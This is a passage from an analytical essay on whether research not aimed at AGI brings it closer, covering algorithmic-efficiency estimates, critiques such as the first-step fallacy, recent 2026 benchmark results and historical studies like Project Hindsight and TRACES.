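Experiments of this kind give lower rates than studies of finished models. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the data are scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which the researchers combined into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's place on the scale depends on its training compute F as follows:

capability = k × ln F + b

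Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the method. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimated efficiency gain is very sensitive to k, because if extra compute helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the progress. One family of Meta's models implied a 4-fold yearly gain and another implied a 20-fold gain. The full range ran from no gain to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale, so they assumed that it does not.

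Ho's best guess in the 2026 review is higher, at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It includes post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Estimates based on a few leading models can be far off. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

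Ho finds even a tenfold efficiency gain per year hard to explain by algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out in late 2024, nearly six years after GPT-2. At that rate, its methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't differ enough to account for such a gain, so Ho looks to data and scale to explain the rest.

Byrnes puts the contribution of algorithms much lower. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the settings that suit it, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. This excludes gains from better data, methods for handling long texts and faster code. He stresses that he is not an expert on training language models.

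As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6-fold of this, better learning algorithms for 5-fold, faster code for 2.5-fold and better data for 8-fold. These factors multiply to 600, but they are his guesses, and other combinations would fit equally well.

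| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Initial training of published language models | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Initial training at 2023 compute, compared with an LSTM | 2.1x |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data together, in small models | 1.57x |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on many benchmarks | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Ho's review | All training, including post-training | 10x (2x to 50x) |
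| Byrnes | The core learning algorithm, since the Transformer | up to 1.3x |

Much of the variation in estimated efficiency gains comes from measuring different things. The lowest estimates cover small models or the learning algorithm alone, while the highest include data and post-training. Experimenters find only the improvements they think to test, so their totals tend to be too low. Estimates based on finished models can be too high, because developers may prepare a model for the tests researchers use to score it.

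Forecasts may count some efficiency gains twice. Byrnes gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60 per cent of their top speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40 per cent. Engineers then restore it to 60 per cent. They might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but it only lets the company use the larger set of chips as efficiently as it used the original set. A forecaster who already assumes that the new chips run at 60 per cent should not count the 1.5-fold gain as well.

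For the argument about undirected research, the most useful figure is the rate at which training efficiency would keep improving if nobody were trying to build the most capable model. None of these studies isolates that rate. Their totals combine gains from product work with gains from research at companies that openly aim at AGI, and Gundlach's result suggests that part of the measured gain depends on those companies' growing training runs.

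### Cheaper models and more capable ones

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much developers had reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and what had raised the highest level reached. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then separated each score into the effects of compute, release date and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model.

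Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared by all developers raised training efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period they studied, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those parts. Over the same period, the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. They estimate that a 7.5-fold gain would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, while a 5,000-fold gain would raise it to about 95 per cent. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute.

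The 5,000-fold figure compares just two models, an early Llama model from Meta and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, which would be only about 56-fold over the two and a half years the sample covers. The figure therefore probably exaggerates how far growth in compute outpaced improvements in methods across the industry.

The Rosetta Stone study suggests a more even split between compute and better methods. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 of that with compute held fixed. Both studies show that compute is important at the frontier, but better methods could account for anywhere from a tenth to roughly half of the gains.

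Savings were much larger below the frontier. After adjusting for lucky guesses, the compute used to train the smallest model to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Even after accounting for compute, date and developer, a model near the top of the efficiency range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

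Some of these savings depend on an existing larger model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance and used 3 per cent of its training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so distillation can look like a huge gain in efficiency. But a developer whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train cannot distil it into a better one with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

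Researchers have measured these savings only at capability levels below AGI. A 50-fold saving on an easy test brings AGI closer only if the same methods also save compute at the level AGI requires. Distillation and strict data filtering may not save compute at that level. The Transformer's advantage, however, grew with scale, at least up to 2023 models.

Cheaper training can still let developers with small budgets catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends the same amount every year with one whose spending keeps growing. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. On a test with a maximum score, both eventually approach the maximum and the gap between their scores closes, but on a measure with no maximum it may never close.

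They illustrate this with two programmers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes. Once mistakes are rare, this programmer gains little from a more expensive model. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, and keeps benefiting from larger models. In both cases, efficiency work makes existing abilities more widely available, but only growth at the frontier shows what a more capable model could do.

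### How savings become capability

The simplest way to turn an efficiency gain into capability is to do a larger training run. If a new method needs half the compute for the same result, a company with a fixed budget can train a model with twice the effective compute. On the Rosetta Stone scale, that adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units, a little over a fifth of what leading models gain in a year. The company gets this improvement only if the method works at the larger size and there is enough good data for the run. If it keeps the old model and lowers its prices instead, its customers benefit but its best model does not improve.

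Lower prices can indirectly lead to larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. A cheaper product could have a similar effect by attracting customers. The researchers note, however, that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, so a saving on one product may have little influence on the size of the next run.

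A company can also use the saving to run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Halving the compute needed for each experiment would let researchers test twice as many ideas with the same chips. This speeds up progress if they have more good ideas than they have the compute to test, but not if they lack good ideas. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

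Cheap, small-scale experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The reverse can happen too. The Transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models than in large ones. A new method could even perform worse than the old one in small models but better in large ones. Finding such methods takes large test runs, which a team working on a cheap product has little reason to pay for.

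Efficiency work on ordinary products can therefore contribute very little or a great deal. Most changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the compute, and the savings partly overlapped. A product team that finds another such change may give frontier developers a few months' advantage at most, or nothing if their methods already achieve the same effect. Occasionally, a change made for a narrow purpose saves far more compute at larger scale. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation, and its largest efficiency gains appeared only after other developers had trained much larger models with it.

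## Whether partial advances add up

Better chips, more efficient training and brain maps bring AGI closer only if a partial advance has some value while another ingredient is missing. This is the argument's fourth premise, and critics of AI disputed it decades before anyone measured algorithmic efficiency.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers took limited early successes as first steps towards thinking machines. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted his term for this mistake, the first-step fallacy. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of it as the belief that researchers are "inching along a continuum" with AI at the far end, which makes even a trivial improvement look like progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a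 tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The reasoning Dreyfus attacked has three steps:

1. Programs can already do some things that take intelligence in people.
2. A continuous path leads from these programs to full AI.
3. Each improvement moves the programs along that path.

Dreyfus rejected the argument's second step. When people call something a first step, they assume that there is a last one and that more steps of the same kind will reach it. A monkey climbing a tree gets nearer to the moon with every branch, but once it reaches the top, climbing better won't get it any closer.

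Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the same criticism to narrow skills. She argues that when a machine does something amazing in one area, people assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum and conclude that the whole field is much further along. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, all of which people described as steps towards something more general.

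Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thinks the obstacle is common sense. She means basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations. The expert systems of the 1980s failed because the specialists who wrote their rules relied on common sense without noticing, and so left it out. Deep learning systems often find shortcuts, patterns that give the right answers in training but fail elsewhere.

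This history is good evidence that people have often mistaken limited advances for progress towards general intelligence. It doesn't rule out a path to general intelligence, and sceptics have misjudged obstacles too. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the AI pioneer Seymour Papert made fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024, Google DeepMind demonstrated a robot arm that plays it about as well as an amateur.

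The charge is also weaker against ingredients than against skills. A metallurgist who developed a heat-resistant alloy for aircraft engines in the 1940s did not get any closer to the moon, but rocket engineers later needed such alloys. Someone who says that cheap chips bring AGI closer is likewise calling them an ingredient, and need not believe that a chip is slightly intelligent.

Dreyfus's supporters can answer that people know which alloys mattered only because they now know how to build a moon rocket. Nobody knows which advances will matter for AGI. Chips are a fairly safe guess, because an AGI has to run on some kind of hardware. A training method that suits only Transformers is a riskier guess, since AGI may not use a Transformer.

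### Three ways to combine ingredients

According to the forum reply to Venky1024, developing some ingredients now means there will be less left to do once somebody finds the missing one. Whether this is right depends on how the ingredients combine.

Suppose that AGI needs a score of 10 on each of three ingredients. Chips are at 4, software tools at 5 and the learning algorithm at 1. Video game companies then pay for better chips, which doubles the chip score to 8. Later, somebody finds the right algorithm, which raises the algorithm score to 10. The table compares three rules for combining the scores.

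| Rule | Needed for AGI | At the start | Chips doubled | Algorithm found, old chips | Algorithm found, chips doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scores add | 30 | 10 | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| The scores multiply | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| The lowest score sets the limit | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If the scores add, better chips contribute 4 points whether or not anyone has found the algorithm. This is a poor model of AGI as a whole, because it implies that enough chips could make up for having no learning algorithm, but some parts of AI do work roughly this way. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that solves ARC puzzles by searching for explicit rules, without a neural network. It solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When they combined it with the neural network that had won the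 previous year's contest, the combination scored 31.5 per cent on the contest's own puzzles, which they say is better than either could do alone.

Effective compute is the product of the scores for chips and algorithms. At the start, the total has to grow 50-fold, and doubling the score for chips reduces this to 25-fold. The doubling has the same proportional effect before and after the discovery. But if the score for algorithms were 0, the total would stay at 0 no matter how good the chips were. Venky1024's suspicion that AI was hardly closer to AGI than in the 1950s makes most sense if the score for algorithms is close to zero.

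If the lowest score sets the limit, doubling the chips doesn't raise the total at first, and the extra chips are an overhang that only helps once somebody finds the algorithm. The total then jumps from 1 to 5 instead of 4, and software tools become the new limit.

Partial advances bring AGI closer in the sense that more of the parts exist, but they may not make it arrive sooner, because its date depends on whichever part arrives last. Suppose chips will be good enough in 10 years and the algorithm will take 20. If the chips are ready in 7 years instead, AGI still takes 20. But if the algorithm takes only 5 years, having the chips 3 years earlier brings AGI forward from year 10 to year 7.

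Forecasters don't know which case applies. If they think each is equally likely, the average date moves from year 15 to year 13.5. The forum reply therefore holds even under the least favourable rule, as long as the improved ingredient might have been the last to arrive. Someone certain that the algorithm will take longest should expect no gain from better chips, unless the chips also help researchers find the algorithm.

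A small overhang became apparent in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's engineers changed only two settings of the software around the model. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. It already had most of the ability it needed, but could not use it without a better memory.

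### Many small innovations or a few deep insights

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in a long online debate in 2008 about what was still needed to build advanced AI. Hanson expected it to come from many small innovations across many fields, much as economic growth does. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work would matter most.

If Hanson is right, undirected research should account for a large part of progress toward AGI, although each project contributes very little. Many ingredients would improve gradually, and no single missing idea would delay the rest. If Yudkowsky is right, most undirected research adds chips and tools. These could still make AGI arrive sooner by reducing how much anyone has to understand to build it, but the timing would depend heavily on a few discoveries that nobody can schedule.

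Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes a related disagreement about what happens once AI systems can improve themselves. In one scenario, the world economy as a whole continues to drive AI research, and each AI contributes at most a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the other scenario, an AI quickly makes itself far more intelligent by improving its own algorithms and getting more hardware. Yudkowsky supports this second scenario by arguing from human evolution that large gains in ability don't seem to need ever larger amounts of work, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it.

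He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction levels off if k is below 1 and keeps growing by itself if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. As his team slowly withdrew a control rod, the output rose and levelled off several times. After they pulled the rod out a final twelve inches, the output doubled every two minutes, with k at only 1.0006.

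Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and he is asking whether an AI's improvements would feed on themselves. But Fermi's pile also shows how partial advances can add up almost invisibly. The first 56 layers could not sustain a reaction by themselves, but the reaction needed them. Nobody can count the advances AGI still needs the way Fermi, who knew the physics, could count his remaining layers.

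Evidence from language models supports parts of both views. Two changes account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, which looks more like a few insights than a steady accumulation. But one of them, the Transformer, came from work on translation, so a deep insight can come from research that isn't aimed at general intelligence. The Transformer's large gains also depended on chips and software that thousands of people had improved.

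### Why algorithms improve about as fast as hardware

In the figures that Grace was collecting for her study of algorithmic progress, Hanson noticed that algorithms and hardware usually improved at rates within a factor of two of each other. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asked why the rates should be so similar when huge companies with large research budgets make chips, while many small groups write algorithms and copy from each other.

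One of his examples is the simulation of many bodies that attract each other, such as stars. Over 30 years, hardware made these calculations 10 million times faster and algorithms made them 10 billion times faster. The totals differ a thousandfold, but the yearly gains were about 1.7-fold for hardware and 2.2-fold for algorithms.

Hanson considered four explanations. Digital technologies might simply improve quickly, engineers in both fields might benefit from better software, or better algorithms might make better chips possible. He favoured the fourth, that better chips make better algorithms possible. Researchers may have plenty of decent ideas but lack the computing power to try them. Or they may already know methods that are faster on large problems but take too much setting up to be worth using on small computers.

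If so, chips help people find the missing algorithm. In the example where chips are ready in 7 years instead of 10 and the algorithm would take 20, the extra computing power might reduce the 20 years to 18. Premise four would then hold even when algorithms are the scarcest ingredient. Deep learning fits this account fairly well. Researchers had known about multilayer networks since the 1970s, as Mitchell points out, but the networks needed large datasets, fast parallel chips and better training before they solved hard problems.

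If Hanson's explanation is right, efficiency research does little to bring AGI closer. He concluded that governments should subsidise hardware rather than algorithms, because with less research on algorithms the gains would still come, only a bit later. A new efficiency trick would mostly be a sign that chips had become good enough for somebody to find it.

He also predicted that algorithms for parallel chips, which do many calculations at once, would keep improving, while progress on algorithms for single processors would slow. His reason was that single processors had stopped getting much faster while parallel chips continued to improve. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions systematically. Sherry and Thompson's later survey makes the coincidence less striking, because nearly half of the algorithm families it covered had hardly improved despite the same growth in hardware.

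### Whether progress can delay AGI

The three rules in the table assume that an advance either helps or does nothing, but some researchers think progress on the wrong approach can delay AGI. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles and co-founded ARC Prize, said in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set AGI back by perhaps five to ten years. He said its success had led companies to stop publishing their best research and had drawn nearly everyone into language models and away from other ideas. Yann LeCun, who built the digit-reading network of 1989, called language models an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI and has advised students who want to reach that goal to work on something else.

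Mitchell quotes an older version of this complaint from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks researchers stayed too long with the idea that the mind is a computer because ever faster chips kept giving them results that felt like progress. Her history suggests that a popular approach can also cause delay when its failure reduces funding for the whole field. Funding fell when the promises of the 1960s failed, and it fell again in the late 1980s. By 1990, people were advising Mitchell to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

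On this view, efficiency gains could delay AGI. A method that makes language models cheaper also makes them more attractive to investors and students. Suppose the right algorithm would take 20 years to find, and the popularity of language models delays its discovery by three years. AGI then arrives in year 23, however many chips are available.

But the claim assumes that the popular approach is a dead end and that the people and money it attracts would otherwise have gone to something better. The second assumption is doubtful, because language models also brought new people and money into AI. If a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 while the share working on other approaches falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the number working on them still doubles from 500 to 1,000.

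The new approach would also reuse much of what was built for the old one. Byrnes, who shares LeCun's doubts about language models, expects chips, data centres and software to carry over. Researchers can also use language models directly to develop alternatives to them. Case and Danger, who want AI to make more use of explicit rules, used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, to help with the code and research for their solver.

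Nobody has measured the delay. Chollet's estimate of five to ten years is his own judgement about what researchers would otherwise have done, and it is hard to see what data could confirm it. A delay is most plausible for university researchers who cannot afford large training runs but feel obliged to study language models anyway. It is least plausible for chips, because a different approach could use them too.

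### What recent models show

If progress in language models will stop short of general intelligence, the models should at some point stop improving on tests that their training did not prepare them for. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this because its designers built it around unfamiliar games. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored about half a per cent, while people could solve every game. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

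The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent is a larger example of the overhang seen in July. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, because every developer's model gets the same software. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do when its developers supply all the parts.

Much cheaper systems have also improved. Entrants in the 2026 ARC Prize contest had to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without internet access. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives their score in the 4 December results as 91.25 per cent. It also reports that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the main prize, which nobody had won before. In 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model had scored 7.8 per cent on the same benchmark.

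METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a different measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original chart, from 2025, showed leading models' horizons doubling about every seven months. Among more recent models, the doubling time has been about four months. The chart makes first-step reasoning easy because it puts short and long tasks on one line, as if a year-long project were a longer version of an hour's work.

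The measurements have problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The second finding might not hold if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which the check could not test.

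Progress also looks different on work that needs judgement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results that included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design a new test for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a research idea is good.

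Mathematics shows how far models can go when a computer can check their work. In late November, *AI #196*, a newsletter by thezvi, reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak support for such a large claim, but even a confirmed proof would fit the pattern Mitchell warned about, in which people take an amazing result in one area as a sign of general intelligence. The next week's issue, *AI #197*, described the newest leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessor.

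Companies' own records show similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its AI agents finished on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent. But success rates varied by type of task, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

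Suppose a project needed one task of each kind, and success on one had no effect on the others. By the multiplication rule, an agent would finish the project 0.79 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 7 per cent of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise this to only about 9 per cent, while perfect coding would raise it to about 28 per cent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

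Even unreliable agents can speed up research when people supervise them. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute did not cause this speed-up. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered this figure very uncertain.

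This is the most direct evidence for the fourth premise. Today's models lack some of what AGI needs, yet they already help people develop their successors. METR also saw no sign of anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. But the scores come mostly from tasks that are easy to check, so they may not reflect progress on what is missing. Outsiders also cannot check METR's reasoning because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

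Continued progress can be strong evidence against a sceptic's view without settling the question. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a sceptic was 80 per cent sure in 2024 that language models were a dead end. They also thought that a dead-end approach had a one-in-four chance of producing results like these by the end of 2026, and that an approach leading to AGI had a three-in-four chance. By Bayes' rule, their confidence that language models are a dead end should fall to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15), or about 57 per cent. The sceptic can accept Dreyfus's point that early success does not guarantee the final step and still change their estimate.

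### Why critics still say no

When OpenAI launched Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on it as the moment when AGI was created. ARC Prize disagreed, even though the model had scored almost perfectly on its test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation disagreed because the test's games are closed worlds with fixed rules, while real life is much more open-ended. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra learned these games more efficiently than most people, but they cover only a small part of the skills people can acquire.

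ARC Prize has already replaced its test twice, and a supporter of Astra could complain that it moves the goal whenever a model reaches it. The foundation openly says it does this, because each test is meant to measure the gap that remains. This is a reasonable way to find what models still lack, but a rising score on any one version is little help in predicting how many more versions there will be.

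The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples, and that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules. LeCun thinks a system needs a world model, an internal picture of how the world works that lets it predict the results of its actions. He thinks predicting text is a poor way to get one.

Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 complicates both objections. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves. The foundation calls these notes "compact symbolic world models". LeCun can reply that he means a world model learned from watching the physical world, which has no grid or fixed turns, and that a puzzle game doesn't test that.

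## How much AI depends on research aimed elsewhere

Undirected research can give AI developers something useful and still make little difference to when AGI arrives, because the developers might soon have produced the same thing themselves. Measuring the difference means estimating how much later AI would have reached its present level if all undirected research had stopped at some earlier date.

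Tracing an idea to its origin does not answer this counterfactual question. In 1896 the Italian doctor Scipione Riva-Rocci introduced the arm cuff for measuring blood pressure. *A Page in the story of hypertension* (Comroe, 1978) quotes an apology in which Riva-Rocci says he learned of another inventor's improved instrument only after finishing his own. If he had read about it first, historians might now trace his cuff to that instrument, even though he did not need it to build the cuff.

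Suppose AI developers adopted an outside idea in 2022 and would otherwise have found their own version in 2024. Losing the idea would have delayed them by at most two years, and less if something else, such as a chip shortage, was already holding them back. The delays from losing several ideas can't simply be added together, because ten teams could replace ten ideas at the same time, while one small team would have to replace them one at a time and neglect its other work.

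AI's present level is also hard to define. In a pilot study of forecasts about AI research, METR (2025) measured progress in effective compute, which requires knowing when two models perform equally well. No single benchmark can show this for very different models, so METR counted two models as equal if an imaginary panel of experts with many tests available would judge them equal. Undirected research might have brought one ability forward by years and another hardly at all, and a single figure for the delay would hide this difference.

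Researchers have studied the dependence of one field on another most thoroughly in weapons and medicine.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know which research had improved its weapons. For Project Hindsight, teams of specialists took 20 recent systems, such as the Minuteman missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft, and compared each with the older equipment it replaced. They listed the new ideas behind the improvement and traced each one back to the people who first conceived and tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and found 710 of these ideas, which they called "events".

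Most of the events came from people trying to solve a military problem. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the project's final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, found that 61 per cent of the events were aimed at a particular weapon system. The Defense Department had paid for about 85 per cent of the new knowledge, although industry and other agencies accounted for nearly 40 per cent of spending on similar research. A 1967 summary of the results attributed 0.3 per cent of the events, or about two of the 710, to undirected science.

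The method was bound to find little undirected science, because the teams considered only work done since the Second World War and compared each weapon with its predecessor, which left out everything the two had in common. Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, acknowledged that engineers had learned Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as students. He also thought it unlikely that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics, the physics of electrons. Yet the teams could count the transistor as a single event, the same as a small improvement to a fuse.

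The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers traced five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video recorder, magnetic materials called ferrites, and a laboratory technique for trapping molecules in frozen gas. They set no limit on how far back they looked, and for ferrites, which computers used as memory in the 1950s, they went back to work on crystals in 1895. About 70 per cent of the events they found were "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, and they concluded that all five innovations originated in such research.

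The different periods explain part of the disagreement. In the TRACES data, 70 per cent of nonmission events occurred at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of mission-oriented ones. Suppose there were 70 nonmission events and 30 mission-oriented ones. A study that looked back only 20 years would find 21 of the 70 and about 19 of the 30. The nonmission share of events would fall from 70 per cent to about 53 per cent, still far above Hindsight's 0.3 per cent.

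Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore looked for other explanations in "Where does innovation come from?" (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). TRACES covered new products up to their introduction, while Hindsight covered better versions of existing ones. Each TRACES team classified its own events, and may have classified as nonmission some work that Hindsight would have called technology. Pirtle and Moore doubt that a longer period would have changed Hindsight's result much, because the number of events was already falling well before the 20-year limit. They suspect that basic science matters most for the first version of a technology and much less for later improvements.

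Both methods could be applied to AI, and they would probably disagree again. A Hindsight team would compare a new language model with the previous one and find mostly changes made inside AI companies. A TRACES team would go back to the first artificial neurons, the invention of the transistor and the calculus behind backpropagation. Hindsight's method is better for judging what would have happened if undirected research had stopped a few years ago, while TRACES's is better if the research had stopped before anyone had built a useful neural network. Neither study estimated how quickly engineers would have found replacements for the missing research.

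### Medical advances

Comroe and Dripps (1974) recalled that the Johnson administration used Hindsight in 1966 to support its policy on basic research. Comroe and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, thought a study of medicine would give a different result. They asked doctors to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease over the previous 30 years. Then, with consultants' help, they examined about 4,000 articles to find the work that had made these advances possible.

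In their 1976 paper they reported that 62 per cent of the key articles described basic research. People usually quote this figure, but the 41 per cent whose authors were not aiming at a medical use is more relevant to undirected research. The 62 per cent is higher because it includes research into how the body works, even when the authors had a disease in mind. The 41 per cent may be too low, since even a passing reference to a disease made an article "clinically oriented".

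In 1987 Richard Smith, a medical editor, called the study unscientific because Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the doctors, how many replied, or how they combined the votes. Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that it could not be repeated from the published description. They then developed a method based on citations. Starting with recent papers on each of five advances, they kept the most cited, collected the papers these had cited, and repeated the process several times. After going back about 17 years, they classed only 2 to 21 per cent of the research as basic.

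Their method also had serious problems. They classified each paper by the journal it appeared in, so a laboratory study in a medical journal could count as clinical. Dario Ringach, in Speaking of Research's *In defense of “the scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), points out that about 40 per cent of the papers were classified as "unknown". Leaving these out would raise the top of the range from 21 to about 35 per cent. Ringach was defending animal research, which depends on the reputation of basic science, but Jonathan Grant had told him by email that he too had come to think the classification was too crude.

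Estimates of basic research's share in medicine range from 2 to 62 per cent, depending largely on who classified the papers and how. Classification would be even harder in a similar study of AI, because many AI papers could count as either basic research or product development, and a company's reasons for doing the work are often not in the paper.

The medical studies also cover a field in which basic and applied researchers both study living bodies. A discovery about blood vessels in dogs is likely to hold in people, but a discovery about dopamine cells may have no counterpart in a Transformer. The shares from the medical studies are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much AI depends on biology.

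### Patents

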